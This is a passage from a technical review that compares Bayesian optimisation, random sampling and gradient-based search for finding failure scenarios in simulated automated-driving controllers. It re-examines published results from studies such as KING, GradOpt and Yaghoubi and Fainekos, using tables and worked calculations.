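BO can also search for changes to the scenery. In simulated attacks on neural networks that drive directly from camera images, a few black lines on the road were enough to cause failures, especially on right turns. BO chose the lines when there were too many possible patterns to try them all. A gradient-based attack in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving with Fast and Differentiable Image Compositing* (2020) was far more effective than a BO attack in CARLA.

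In *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* (2021), Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues had the same aim as the 2018 cut-in test. They fitted a GP to simulated runs, used it to predict the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, and directed further tests towards the most critical settings on that boundary.

They then used the same GP for a variance-based sensitivity analysis, which works out how much of the variation in the outcome comes from each parameter. If the other car's starting lane accounts for almost none of it, for example, the tester can fix the lane and search fewer parameters. This analysis needs a great many evaluations. A GP can supply them with very little computation, although they are only as accurate as its fit. *Accelerated safety evaluation of automated vehicles using modified Bayesian optimization* (2026),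 published in a mechanical engineering journal in May, also studies such boundaries.

### A close relative of BO against random sampling

None of these driving tests shows how random sampling would have done on the same problem. *Learning Critical Scenarios in Feedback Control Systems for Automated Driving* (Zhu, Bemporad and colleagues, 2022) makes that comparison, using a method much like BO. The method fits a smooth surface through past results and adds a bonus for settings far from any earlier test, in place of the GP uncertainty that BO would use. The controller under test used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next stretch of driving. It drove a very simple car model on a straight two-lane road.

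Zhu and colleagues repeated each test 20 times and counted collisions. With one other car, two parameters and 50 runs, their search found 4 collisions on average and random sampling found none, after rounding. With three other cars, six parameters and 100 runs, the averages were 30 and 2. With five cars and ten parameters, they were 32 and 4. (The random tests came from Latin hypercube sampling.)

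The 15-fold difference in the six-parameter test is a poor guide to how much sooner the model-based search finds a first failure. Random testing produced two collisions in 100 runs, so it would take about 50 runs on average to reach the first. The model-based search chose its first 25 tests by the same kind of sampling, so it could reach a first collision at most two or three times sooner. Most of the extra collisions were repeats, from which an engineer would learn little more than from the first. In one search, 64 of the 100 runs ended in a collision with the same car for the same reason. The tested car changed lanes to avoid a slow vehicle and could not slow down in time for another one in the new lane.

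The two-parameter test is better evidence that a model helps. Random sampling averaged less than half a collision in 50 runs, so it would have needed more than 100 runs on average to find one. In one repeat, the model-based search had found a collision by run 18, five runs after it began using its model to choose tests. But the collisions were all in one corner of the range, where the other car starts close and drives slowly. A tester who began with the four corners would probably have found a collision within four runs.

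In tests of the first version of the controller, the search also found some collisions caused by plain bugs in the code, which Zhu and colleagues say would have been hard to spot beforehand.

### A malicious driver in front of three cruise controllers

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, used BO to look for dangerous driving by someone else. Four cars drive in a line in CARLA. The first belongs to an attacker who wants two of the others to collide without being hit. The three cars behind use adaptive cruise control. When close to the car ahead, each one sets its acceleration to

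a = K_p·(gap − d) + K_v·(speed of the car ahead − own speed),

where d is the distance it tries to keep and the two K values are fixed. This is about as simple as a driving controller gets.

In the first tests, the attacker followed one of two fixed patterns of braking and accelerating, a persistent one with three parameters or an intermittent one with six. In later tests, the attacker could choose any throttle or brake command every six seconds, with a smooth curve between commands, so a 42-second attack had eight parameters. The score measured how close a run came to achieving both the attacker's goals. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with the cross-entropy method, which draws tests from a probability distribution and shifts it towards the draws that scored best. Each method had 100 runs per combination of settings.

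| Attack | Successful attacks, BO | Successful attacks, cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent pattern | 246 | 185 |
| Intermittent pattern | 178 | 169 |
| Free commands, starting from rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Free commands, starting at speed | 1,840 | 869 |

BO performed better every time, with the largest margin when the attacker could choose its commands freely. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit of 100 runs, which was too few for cross-entropy to settle on a good distribution. In the successful attacks from rest, the attacker brakes at once, accelerates hard after about 6 seconds so that a gap opens and the followers speed up, and brakes hard again at about 12 seconds. The earlier tests with fixed patterns could not have produced this manoeuvre.

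However, successes were common. If the tests covered every whole metre of following distance from 3 to 15, at three speeds, each method had 3,900 runs for each type of free attack. On that assumption, BO succeeded in 41% of its runs from rest and cross-entropy in 9%. The comparison didn't include random sampling, which might also have found a failure quickly when failures were this frequent.

BO had two weaknesses that the counts don't show. It found more crashes in total, but with the intermittent pattern, only cross-entropy found attacks in which the driver first pulls away from the others and then brakes suddenly. BO also kept running tests that failed in the same way. When the cars followed each other at 2 to 4 metres with the same pattern, 263 of BO's 300 runs ended with the attacker's own car in a crash, which counts as a failed attack, compared with 105 for cross-entropy. This may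 be because BO's model had to learn a single score for two goals. Ghosh and colleagues found that in this situation, using one GP for a combined margin can send the search to the wrong places.

### A highway planner, with two scores and two acquisition functions

The highway tests by Awasthi and colleagues are the most informative of the BO studies because the team also ran a full grid, which showed them where the failures were. They tested an MPC planner that decides whether to follow, overtake or stop behind a slower car, and simulated the vehicle in CarMaker. The planner received positions directly, with no cameras or object detection, so this too was a test of one component, not a full stack.

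Awasthi and colleagues tried both of their scores. For runs that leave the road, they used the sideways distance, which is a graded score. For runs with no valid plan, they used the status code of the planner's solver, which is effectively pass or fail. They combined these scores with two acquisition functions and ran ten searches for each combination. A search ended when it had found both types of failure or, in the three-parameter version, after 150 runs if it had not.

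| Set | Parameters | Score | Acquisition function | Result of ten searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | Pass/fail | Thompson sampling | Found both types every time |
| B | 3 | Graded | Thompson sampling | Found both types every time, with no unusually slow search |
| C | 3 | Graded | Probability of improvement | Missed a type in 5 searches |
| D | 3 | Pass/fail | Probability of improvement | Missed a type in 2 searches |
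| E | 6 | Graded | Thompson sampling | Slow and erratic on the rarer type, with one search of 472 runs |
| F | 6 | Alternating | Thompson sampling | Faster and steadier than E on the rarer type |

Set C used a greedy acquisition function, probability of improvement, with a graded score for sideways movement. Large sideways movements happen when the car overtakes at a much higher speed than the car ahead, so the model directed the search towards those runs. Once a search found a run that left the road, probability of improvement kept it close to that run. The sideways score doesn't indicate where the planner will fail to find a plan, so half of the searches never found that type of failure. Thompson sampling with the same score (set B) explored widely enough to find both types.

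With the pass/fail score, by contrast, every run gets the same value until the planner first fails to find a plan. A GP fitted to identical values predicts that value everywhere, and only its uncertainty varies, so the search goes wherever it has tested least. This is a reasonable way to look for failures that give no warning, but until one is found the model does little more than spread the tests out.

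In the six-parameter version, the planner did not account for wind or road friction, and at high speed its overtaking manoeuvres carried the car off the road across much of the range. The car's starting position in its lane made little difference. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable. On the iciest test road, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 159 metres to stop, but the longest starting gap was 100 metres. No planner could stop the car in time behind a stationary one, although it might still steer around it.

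Off-road runs were so common here that the search in set E found them almost immediately. It took much longer to find the rarer failure, having no valid plan, because the graded score kept drawing the search towards off-road runs. In set F, the model learned from the two scores in alternate rounds, so half of its choices were not drawn towards off-road runs. As a result, the average, median and spread of the run counts all fell. Alternating the scores needs no extra simulations, since each one produces both scores, but it only works if the engineers already know that the second failure exists and have a score for it.

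### Awasthi and colleagues' savings, checked against random sampling

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that BO needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid. In the three-parameter version, the mean and median number of runs before the first failure of each type were below 100, compared with 1,331 for the grid. They left out the means for probability of improvement because some of those searches never finished. In the six-parameter version, they report a saving of two orders of magnitude compared with the grid's 19,800 runs.

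They give no results for random sampling, but the failure shares on their grid make it possible to estimate them. In the three-parameter version, the two types have shares p₁ and p₂ of about 4% each, and the average number of runs to find both is

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) ≈ 23.8 + 25.6 − 12.3 ≈ 37.

This is 36 times fewer runs than the grid, without using a model. Random sampling would find both types within 100 runs in about 97% of searches, so a BO average somewhere below 100 runs doesn't show that BO is better. The probability-of-improvement acquisition function did clearly worse than random sampling. It missed a type in 7 of 20 searches of 150 runs, whereas random sampling would miss one in about 1 in 240 such searches.

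In the six-parameter version, random sampling would need about 28 runs to find the rarer failure, fewer than BO's 30 seed tests. If the seed tests behaved like random draws, they would include both types of failure in about two-thirds of searches, before BO had chosen any tests. Random sampling would need about 700 times fewer runs than the grid, a larger reduction than Awasthi and colleagues report for BO.

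One search took 472 runs to find the rarer failure. Random sampling would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of going that long without finding it, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The model kept directing the search towards the other failure, and therefore away from the rarer one.

These estimates assume that failures make up the same share of the continuous ranges as of the grid, which is only approximately right. The true shares could well be lower, because a grid puts many of its points on the edges of the ranges, especially with only five values for a speed, and failures tend to be near the edges, where speed differences are large and gaps are small. If the shares were half as large, random sampling would need about 74 runs to find both failure types in the three-parameter version, still under 100. In the six-parameter version, it would need about 55 runs to find the rarer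 type, and the chance of needing at least 472 would still be roughly 1 in 6,000.

BO can improve very little on random sampling when the planner fails in 8% of one grid and 35% of the other. It could help more if failures were much rarer. If only one setting in 1,000 failed, a search that still needed 100 runs would take about a tenth as many runs as random sampling. Whether BO would still need only 100 depends on the score. Sideways distance might lead it to a small off-road region, because the car drifts further out as the settings approach the failure. If a planner works normally at one setting and finds no plan at the next, BO has no such gradual change in the score to follow and would have to find the failure more or less by chance.

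## The case for using gradients of the controller and the vehicle motion

A black-box search gets little information from each simulation. In Ghosh and colleagues' braking example, BO chose 100 sensor readings for each run and got back one margin. If the margin fell, the tester could not tell from that result which of the 100 changes was responsible. A backward pass through the same simulation also gives the derivative of the margin with respect to each reading, so the tester can see which readings to change and in which direction. The case for gradient-based search is that testers should use these derivatives when they are easy to compute.

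If the margin were a linear function of d parameters, a black-box search would need d + 1 runs to determine it, while one run with a backward pass would be enough. Real margins are not linear, but the same count applies in any small neighbourhood where the margin is smooth.

### What a backward pass costs

Backpropagation, known in its general form as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, works for any program built from simple operations with known derivatives, not only for neural networks. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) give the standard result, which they credit to work by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky in the 1980s. If a program computes a function in T elementary operations, then computing the function and all its derivatives together takes at most C·T operations, where C depends on the kinds of operation allowed but not on the number of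 inputs. This is because each operation has only a few arguments, and the backward pass handles each link between an operation and an argument once.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6, and typically between 2 and 3. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives an upper limit of 5 for polynomials.

Without derivatives, a tester has to estimate each slope from an extra run, a method called finite differences:

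∂J/∂θᵢ ≈ ( J(θ + h·eᵢ) − J(θ) ) / h

Here J is the margin, θ is the list of parameters and h·eᵢ is a small change to the i-th parameter alone. The estimate takes d + 1 runs. It also has an error that a backward pass avoids, because a small h magnifies rounding errors and a large h adds error from the margin's curvature.

With 100 parameters and one minute per run, finite differences take 101 minutes of computing, while a backward pass typically takes two or three minutes, including the run itself. The 101 runs could be done at once on 101 computers, which would shorten the wait but not the total computing time. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports measured times for a chemistry formula with 50 variables. Computing the gradient took about twice as long as computing the formula itself when using a backward pass, and about 29 times as long when using finite differences.

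The backward pass needs a lot of memory because it uses the intermediate values from the forward run, and a long simulation produces many of them. Programmers often store only some of these values and recompute the rest, which takes extra time. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that a backward pass is also impossible through a third-party simulation package.

### The chain rule in a closed loop

Let sₜ be the state at step t, meaning the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, and let θₜ be the scenario parameters that act at that step, such as another car's acceleration. The simulator produces an observation oₜ = O(sₜ), the controller responds with an action aₜ = π(oₜ), and the motion model computes the next state:

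sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, θₜ)

A small change in one state reaches the next both directly, through the motion of the vehicles, and through what the controller observes and does. The chain rule adds the two effects:

Mₜ = dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a) · (∂π/∂o) · (∂O/∂s)

The derivatives of f describe vehicle motion, and multiplying them over many steps gives the motion gradient. The controller gradient is ∂π/∂o. If the margin J depends on the final state s_T, its slope in the parameters at step t is

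dJ/dθₜ = (dJ/ds_T) · M_T₋₁ · … · Mₜ₊₁ · (∂f/∂θₜ).

The backward pass multiplies the Jacobians in the chain rule from the left, carrying one vector back through the run. It computes the gradient for each step along the way, so earlier steps reuse the work done for later ones. If the margin depends on several moments, the pass adds each moment's contribution when it reaches that moment.

Some of these derivatives are easier to obtain than others. The motion model can be a few lines of equations, and a common choice is the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. The controller gradient requires access to the driving software, and for a car that drives from camera images, ∂O/∂s is the derivative of a rendered image. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the whole gradient path through the observation and the controller, while *Finding Physical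 Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) replaces the camera view with a differentiable approximation.

### Three seconds behind another car

A small example shows what dropping that path does. The tested car follows a lead car. The gap is g metres, and the relative speed r is the lead car's speed minus the tested car's. Each step lasts one second:

g′ = g + r

r′ = r + θ − a

a = 0.1(g − 20) + 0.5r

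The controller sets the tested car's acceleration a and aims for a gap of 20 metres. The scenario parameters θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are the lead car's accelerations in each of the three seconds, and the score is the gap at the end.

An extra metre of gap adds one metre to the next gap and takes 0.1 off the next relative speed, because the controller accelerates a little more. An extra metre per second of relative speed also adds one metre to the next gap. It adds 0.5 to the next relative speed, which is the 1 that carries over minus the controller's 0.5. So if the final gap has slopes p and q in the gap and relative speed at one moment, its slopes a second earlier are p − 0.1q and p + 0.5q. Working backwards from the end gives:

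| Moment | Slope of the final gap in the gap | Slope of the final gap in relative speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 1 second | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Start | 0.75 | 1.65 |

The acceleration θ₀ changes the relative speed at one second by the same amount, so the slope of the final gap with respect to θ₀ is 1.5. The slope for θ₁ is 1, and the slope for θ₂ is 0 because a change of speed in the last second comes too late to affect the gap. The gradient is therefore (1.5, 1, 0). If the cars start 20 metres apart at equal speeds and the lead car brakes at 1 m/s² for the first second only, the final gap is 18.5 metres.

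Finite differences would need four runs to get the same three slopes. The backward pass also gives the slopes in the starting gap and relative speed, 0.75 and 1.65, which would take two more runs with finite differences.

If the tester has only the motion model and treats the tested car's accelerations as a fixed recording, the gradient is (2, 1, 0). This overstates the effect of early braking by a third, because the real controller also brakes and recovers part of the lost gap. The two gradients have the same signs and differ in direction by about 7 degrees. If the lead car can brake at up to 4 m/s², both lead to the same worst test, full braking in the first two seconds, which leaves a gap of 10 metres.

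The approximation gets worse over longer runs. In a ten-second version of the example, the correct slope for θ₀ is only 0.40, because the controller has nine seconds to recover, but the motion model alone gives 9. The motion model also makes braking look most harmful in the first second, when it is actually most harmful in the seventh. The signs still agree, but the two gradients point about 45 degrees apart.

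### An early version, tested on a steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) built a search on this principle in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*. They tested it on two closed-loop systems with neural network controllers, though neither system was a car.

The method requires a linearisation of the closed loop at sampled moments along each run. This is a pair of matrices A and B for which the state x changes at a rate of roughly Ax + Bw, where w is the input the tester controls. The tester doesn't need the system's equations or the network's architecture. The matrices include the controller's reaction, so they contain both parts of the chain rule above. Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems, can calculate them analytically, block by block. It can also estimate them by perturbing the model, which would extend the method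 to black boxes, but Yaghoubi and Fainekos recommend the analytical approach as faster and more accurate. The network must have smooth activation functions, which excludes the very common ReLU.

They wrote the safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time. As with Ghosh and colleagues' rules, minima and maxima give the margin kinks, and it has no derivative there. To get around this, they used software that reports two further things when it computes a margin. One is the critical time t\*, the moment that determines the margin. The other is the critical point z\*, a state in the set that matters for the rule, whose distance from the run at t\* equals the size of the margin. If the rule is that the gap must never reach zero, t\* is the moment of the smallest gap and z\* is the nearest state with no gap. The search then minimises

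J = ½ · |x(t\*) − z\*|²,

which is smooth. The distance from x(t\*) to z\* is also an upper limit on the margin of neighbouring runs, so reducing it reduces the margin locally.

The backward pass starts with λ = x(t\*) − z\* and follows dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ back to the start of the run. At each moment, λ holds the slopes of J with respect to the state, like the rows of the table above. Using a step size h, the search then changes the input at every moment by −h·Bᵀλ(t) and the starting state by −h·λ(0), and clips both to their permitted ranges. If the new run has a lower margin, the search increases h and recomputes t\* and z\*. Otherwise, it reduces h and tries again from the previous best run.

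The smaller of the two systems had two state variables and a five-layer network. Starting from an input of zero, descent found a violation with a margin of −0.00000077. That is so close to zero that it could be an artefact of the numerical simulation.

The steam condenser was harder to make fail. Its controller was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The tester could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Yaghoubi and Fainekos first tried descent alone from three constant flows. Descent reduced the margin from 0.206 to 0.0003 in one case and by similar amounts in the others, but never found a failure.

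They then combined descent with two global searches, random sampling and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current test and mostly keeps those that lower the margin. Descent took over after 50 random samples in a row, or 30 annealing steps, without improvement. They ran each search 50 times, for up to 60 seconds per run.

| Search | Searches that found a failure | Average lowest margin | Average simulations | Average time |
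| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling and descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing and descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 s |

The condenser is a much harder problem than the highway planner, on which random sampling did well. Around 30,000 random runs of the condenser produced no failure. With descent, the search needed on average no more than 37 further runs after the first 50 random ones to find one. The run times also fit the theory. A random run took about 0.1 seconds, and each run in the descent stage took about 0.3 seconds if descent began as early as the rules allowed.

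However, the comparison leaves out BO, and the baselines may have been restricted in a way unrelated to gradients. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same combined search in a yearly competition between falsification tools. In that competition, the annealing stage could use only inputs that stayed constant within each of 12 time intervals, while descent could vary the input freely. If the 2018 baselines had a similar restriction, some of the improvement came from letting the input vary more freely.

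The condenser became a standard problem in that competition and was still used in the edition that Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. Gradient methods have not become the norm there, and most of the tools described treat the system as a black box or search a substitute model fitted to it. One reason may be the manual work that gradients can require. Ernst and colleagues report that zlscheck, a 2020 entrant, computed gradients by automatic differentiation, but its developers had to rewrite every model by hand in another programming language and then check each failure on the original model.

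### Gradients through substitutes

In 2018, Yaghoubi and Fainekos wrote that no mature tool existed for differentiable versions of safety rules. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) introduced one that turns any rule in this logic into a form suitable for backpropagation, and *STLCG++* (2025) made the calculation more efficient for long runs. The usual approach is to replace each minimum with a smooth approximation:

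min(a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ −(1/k) · log( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ) )

With k = 2, the smoothed minimum of gaps of 5 and 6 metres is 4.94 instead of 5, and the gradient puts 88% of the weight on the smaller gap. The approximation is always too low, and the error grows with the number of similar values. If the gap stays at 2 metres for 100 time steps, the smoothed margin is −0.3, which indicates a failure although none occurred. A larger k reduces the error but makes the function more sharply curved. Smoothing also does not remove the margin's separate low points. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* gives these low points, along with the kinks, as the reason so many falsification tools work without derivatives.

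A tester can also get gradients without access to the system's internals, by learning a model of the system. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, fit a neural network to the system's behaviour over time, convert it into a formula and use the formula's exact derivatives to find an input that breaks the rule. They try that input on the real system. If it doesn't cause a failure, they add the run to the data and refit the model.

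They tested the method on a magnet that a neural network keeps levitating. On the easiest of three rules, it found a failure in all ten searches, after an average of 3 experiments. Moonlight, a tool that used BO, had needed 27 or 48 in the 2024 competition, depending on the permitted inputs. On the hardest rule, the new method found a failure in only 6 of 10 searches, after an average of 4.8 experiments, but it was limited to 10 experiments per search. Moonlight found a failure in 9 of 10 searches with one type of input, after an average of 143 experiments, and in none with the other.

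This method gets far more data from each run than BO because it fits its model to the system's motion at every moment, not just to the final margin. That is probably much of the reason it needs fewer runs. But the magnet has a single input and simple dynamics, and a few runs would not be enough to learn how a complete driving stack behaves in traffic.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) make the case for gradients in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, using two planners that work from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Their search adjusts another car's acceleration and steering at every time step. Taking the gradient through the real system would mean differentiating a video renderer that needs about 1.4 GPU-hours for one 5.4-second scene, so they built a stand-in planner. It keeps the part of the original network that plans the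 path, and a small added network feeds it the true positions of the surrounding cars in place of images. Gradients pass through the stand-in and a bicycle model of vehicle motion, so they include the tested car's reaction.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours to produce 50 dangerous scenes for each planner. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take 4,300 GPU-hours, because it would have to render every candidate. Most of that difference comes from leaving out the renderer, which a black-box search on the stand-in could also leave out. They did not run such a search, so the figures don't show how much time the gradients themselves saved.

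The attacks carried over to the real planners. SparseDrive collided with the attacking car in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. Neither planner had been trained on these scenes, so each planner's failure rate is a reasonable check that the search exploited a weakness of the original and not only of the copy.

### A slope describes only the scenario at hand

A gradient shows which small changes would make the current scenario worse, but not where the worst scenario lies. The controller that Zhu and colleagues tested often crashed after changing lanes to avoid a slow vehicle. If gradient descent started from a run in which the car stayed in its lane, the gradient would show how to bring the car closer to the vehicle ahead, but might not reveal that a collision was possible in the next lane.

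Seyam and colleagues also ran into this problem, because a single optimised attack tended to lead back to the same failure. They divided attacks into a 5-by-5 grid by angle of approach and timing of contact, and kept the closest attack in each cell. Each starting scene had a budget of 60 optimisations of 40 steps, or up to 2,400 gradient steps. The comparison of one backward pass with d + 1 runs covers the computation for only one of these steps.

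Gradients can also guide random sampling instead of plain descent. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) samples failures from a probability distribution, using several chains so that they can settle on different types of failure. In all its experiments, including a driving scenario, this needed fewer samples and covered more of the parameter space than black-box baselines. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) tested sampling on robots and power networks, and also found a more diverse set of failures than optimisation did. Using gradients gave solutions with up to ten times lower cost than gradient-free techniques, in as few as half the iterations. This may save no computing time if each gradient-based iteration takes two or three times as long.

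In the condenser experiments, gradient descent succeeded or failed depending on where it started. It failed from all three constant flows that Yaghoubi and Fainekos chose by hand, but succeeded in every search that began with random sampling or annealing. The random-sampling version used more than half of its simulations to find a starting point, and it did not use gradients in that stage.

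## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of search

Three published driving studies compared BO with searches that use derivatives, and their results appear to conflict. In a 2020 study, BO lost to a search that used the controller gradient, and in a 2022 study it lost to one that used the motion gradient. In a 2021 study, it beat every other method tested, including two that estimate gradients. The studies differed in what the search could change, how long it could run and what kind of derivatives the other methods used.

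### Patterns painted on the road

*Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) compared BO with a gradient-based search called GradOpt. The system under test was a neural network that comes with CARLA and steers from camera images alone. Each search looked for a pattern of up to five coloured rectangles that would push the car off its path when painted on the road. Each rectangle had four parameters for shape and position and three for colour, so a pattern had between 7 and 35 parameters. A simpler pattern, one black rectangle, had 4. The 40 scenarios covered straight roads, left bends and right bends, and the network drove all of them without a mistake when the road was unpainted.

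BO had 1,000 simulator runs per scenario, the first 400 of them random. This setup closely followed the one used in the earlier BO attack with painted lines. Adith Boloor led that work and also took part in this comparison, which makes a carelessly weak BO setup less likely.

GradOpt needs the simulator only for 61 preparatory runs. In three of them, it records camera images while driving the clean road, once normally, once with random steering errors to the left and once with random errors to the right. Another 36 runs use coloured markers to show where each point on the road appears in each image. In the remaining 22, a single colour covers the whole area to show how paint looks to the camera. GradOpt can then draw any pattern into the recorded images. Backpropagation through the network gives the effect of each pixel on the steering, and the drawing formula converts this into a gradient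 for each colour value. The edge of a rectangle has no useful derivative, so for each shape parameter GradOpt draws two slightly different versions and uses the difference between the images. It takes 1,000 gradient steps, 250 from each of four random starting patterns.

The search is open-loop because the recorded images come from a car that did not react to the pattern. GradOpt therefore has the controller gradient but no motion gradient. The recordings with steering errors partly make up for this, because they show the view the car would have after starting to drift, when the network would normally correct its course.

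Yang and colleagues then tested the finished patterns in closed loop in CARLA. They measured deviation, which is the average distance between the car's paths with and without the pattern. They also measured an infraction penalty in runs with traffic, with 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Pattern | Parameters | Deviation, BO | Deviation, GradOpt | Penalty, BO | Penalty, GradOpt | Penalty, GradOpt with only the normal recording |
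| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 black rectangle | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 3.80 |
| 1 rectangle | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 | 4.18 |
| 2 rectangles | 14 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| 3 rectangles | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 | 3.79 |
| 4 rectangles | 28 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 3.79 | 6.35 | 5.04 |
| 5 rectangles | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 | 4.17 |

With one coloured rectangle, the two searches were almost level on deviation, and BO was ahead in 55% of the scenarios. With five, GradOpt did at least as well as BO in 82% of them. BO gained nothing in deviation from the extra rectangles. That is a failure of the search, because five identical rectangles on top of each other look the same as one, so the richer patterns include all the simpler ones. (Both searches maximised the change in steering and not the deviation itself, so a small drop would be possible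 even for a perfect search.)

With five rectangles, GradOpt's penalty was 1.92 points higher than BO's, or about one extra lane violation per run. Most of the difference comes from straight roads, where GradOpt averaged 4.86 and BO 1.69. On left bends, BO had the higher penalty with one rectangle (5.53 against 4.79) and with four. Yang and colleagues ran both searches in clear midday weather and then tested the patterns in cloud, in rain and at sunset. GradOpt's patterns still had the higher penalty in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

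The last column of the table gives results for GradOpt without the two recordings of a drifting car. Its patterns still caused more deviation than BO's in every row, but lower penalties in five of the six. So the controller gradient alone was enough to change the car's path, but GradOpt needed some information about the car's later movement to cause more serious errors than BO did.

BO took 7 to 25 hours per scenario and GradOpt at most 2.5. Gradients do not account for the whole saving, or for the drop from 1,000 simulator runs to 61, because a black-box search that drew its patterns into the recorded images would also need only 61 runs. Yang and colleagues did not run BO this way. The widening gap in deviation is better evidence that gradients help, since GradOpt used the same recordings for one rectangle as for five.

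### Other cars that try to cause a collision

Hanselmann and colleagues (2022) compared methods more fairly, giving each the same computing time in the same simulation. Their method, KING, computes gradients through a bicycle model of vehicle motion. They tested a neural network that plans a short path from a top-down map of the road and the surrounding vehicles. The searches controlled one, two or four other cars.

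Each run covered 20 seconds of driving in 80 steps. At every step, each car other than the tested one had one acceleration command and one steering command, which makes 160 parameters for one car, 320 for two and 640 for four. Hanselmann and colleagues chose 80 routes in four CARLA towns, started each search from ordinary traffic without a collision, and gave it 180 seconds on one graphics processor. A search succeeded if the tested car collided with one of the other cars, provided that those cars had stayed on the road and not hit each other.

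Over the three traffic densities, each method therefore made 240 searches:

| Search | Searches that found a collision | Share | Seconds per iteration | Iterations in 180 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 160 | 66.7% | 1.38 | 130 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 156 | 65.0% | 1.73 | 104 |
| SimBA | 154 | 64.2% | 1.38 | 130 |
| CMA-ES | 164 | 68.3% | 1.40 | 129 |
| Bandit-TD | 71 | 29.6% | 4.43 | 41 |
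| Motion gradient | 198 | 82.5% | 1.90 | 95 |
| Motion and controller gradients | 190 | 79.2% | 3.26 | 55 |

SimBA makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. CMA-ES is a widely used evolutionary search, and Bandit-TD uses estimated gradients. The last row comes from the published paper. Hanselmann and colleagues reported 75.8% for the two gradients together in an earlier preprint.

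The motion gradient found 42 more collisions than BO, a difference too large to be due to chance. BO found four fewer collisions than random search, which could easily be due to chance.

The motion-gradient search treats the tested car's last path as fixed and calculates how the other cars should steer and accelerate to get closer to it. It then runs the simulation again with these changes. The gradient does not predict how the tested car will react, but the car can react in the new run, and the next gradient is calculated from its new path. The search needs no derivatives from the driving software, so Hanselmann and colleagues could also use it on TransFuser, a network that drives from camera and laser data. With four other cars, it caused collisions in about 80% of the TransFuser scenarios. They did not run BO on TransFuser.

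A tester could not have replaced the motion gradient with finite differences. With one other car, a single finite-difference gradient takes 161 runs at 1.3 seconds each, or 209 seconds, so the budget would run out before the first step. With four cars it would take almost 16 minutes.

### How much the controller gradient added

A plain run took 1.38 seconds. Computing the motion gradient added about half a second, and computing both gradients raised the total to 3.26 seconds. That is 2.4 times as long as a plain run, in line with the usual factor of two to three for backpropagation. The search with both gradients therefore completed only 55 iterations in the time available, compared with 95 for the search with the motion gradient alone.

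It still found nearly as many collisions. The difference of eight is small enough to be chance, and with four cars the search with both gradients was one collision ahead. In *Supplementary Material for KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues also report a longer preliminary run, in which the two versions had similar results after the same number of iterations. The controller gradient sometimes grew to extreme values, so they had to limit its size.

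In this experiment, using the controller gradient took extra time and brought no clear benefit. That may not hold for better driving software, because the network under test was fairly easy to defeat. Even without an attack, it collided on 17% of a set of busy junction routes, compared with 4% for a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the controller gradient to become more important as driving systems become harder to attack.

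### Why BO did no better than random search

Many of the scenarios were easy. Random search had found a collision in half of them after an average of 9.7 seconds, or about seven runs. The motion gradient took 7.8 seconds and BO took 14.3. But according to Hanselmann and colleagues, BO's first 20 tests in each search were random, and 14.3 seconds is enough for only about ten runs. BO had therefore found collisions in half the scenarios before its model chose any tests, so its slower time is almost no evidence of how well the model works.

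The model mattered only in the harder scenarios, where it chose about 84 tests on average. With roughly 100 results, it had to learn how the score depends on 160 to 640 parameters. BO solved no more scenarios than random search.

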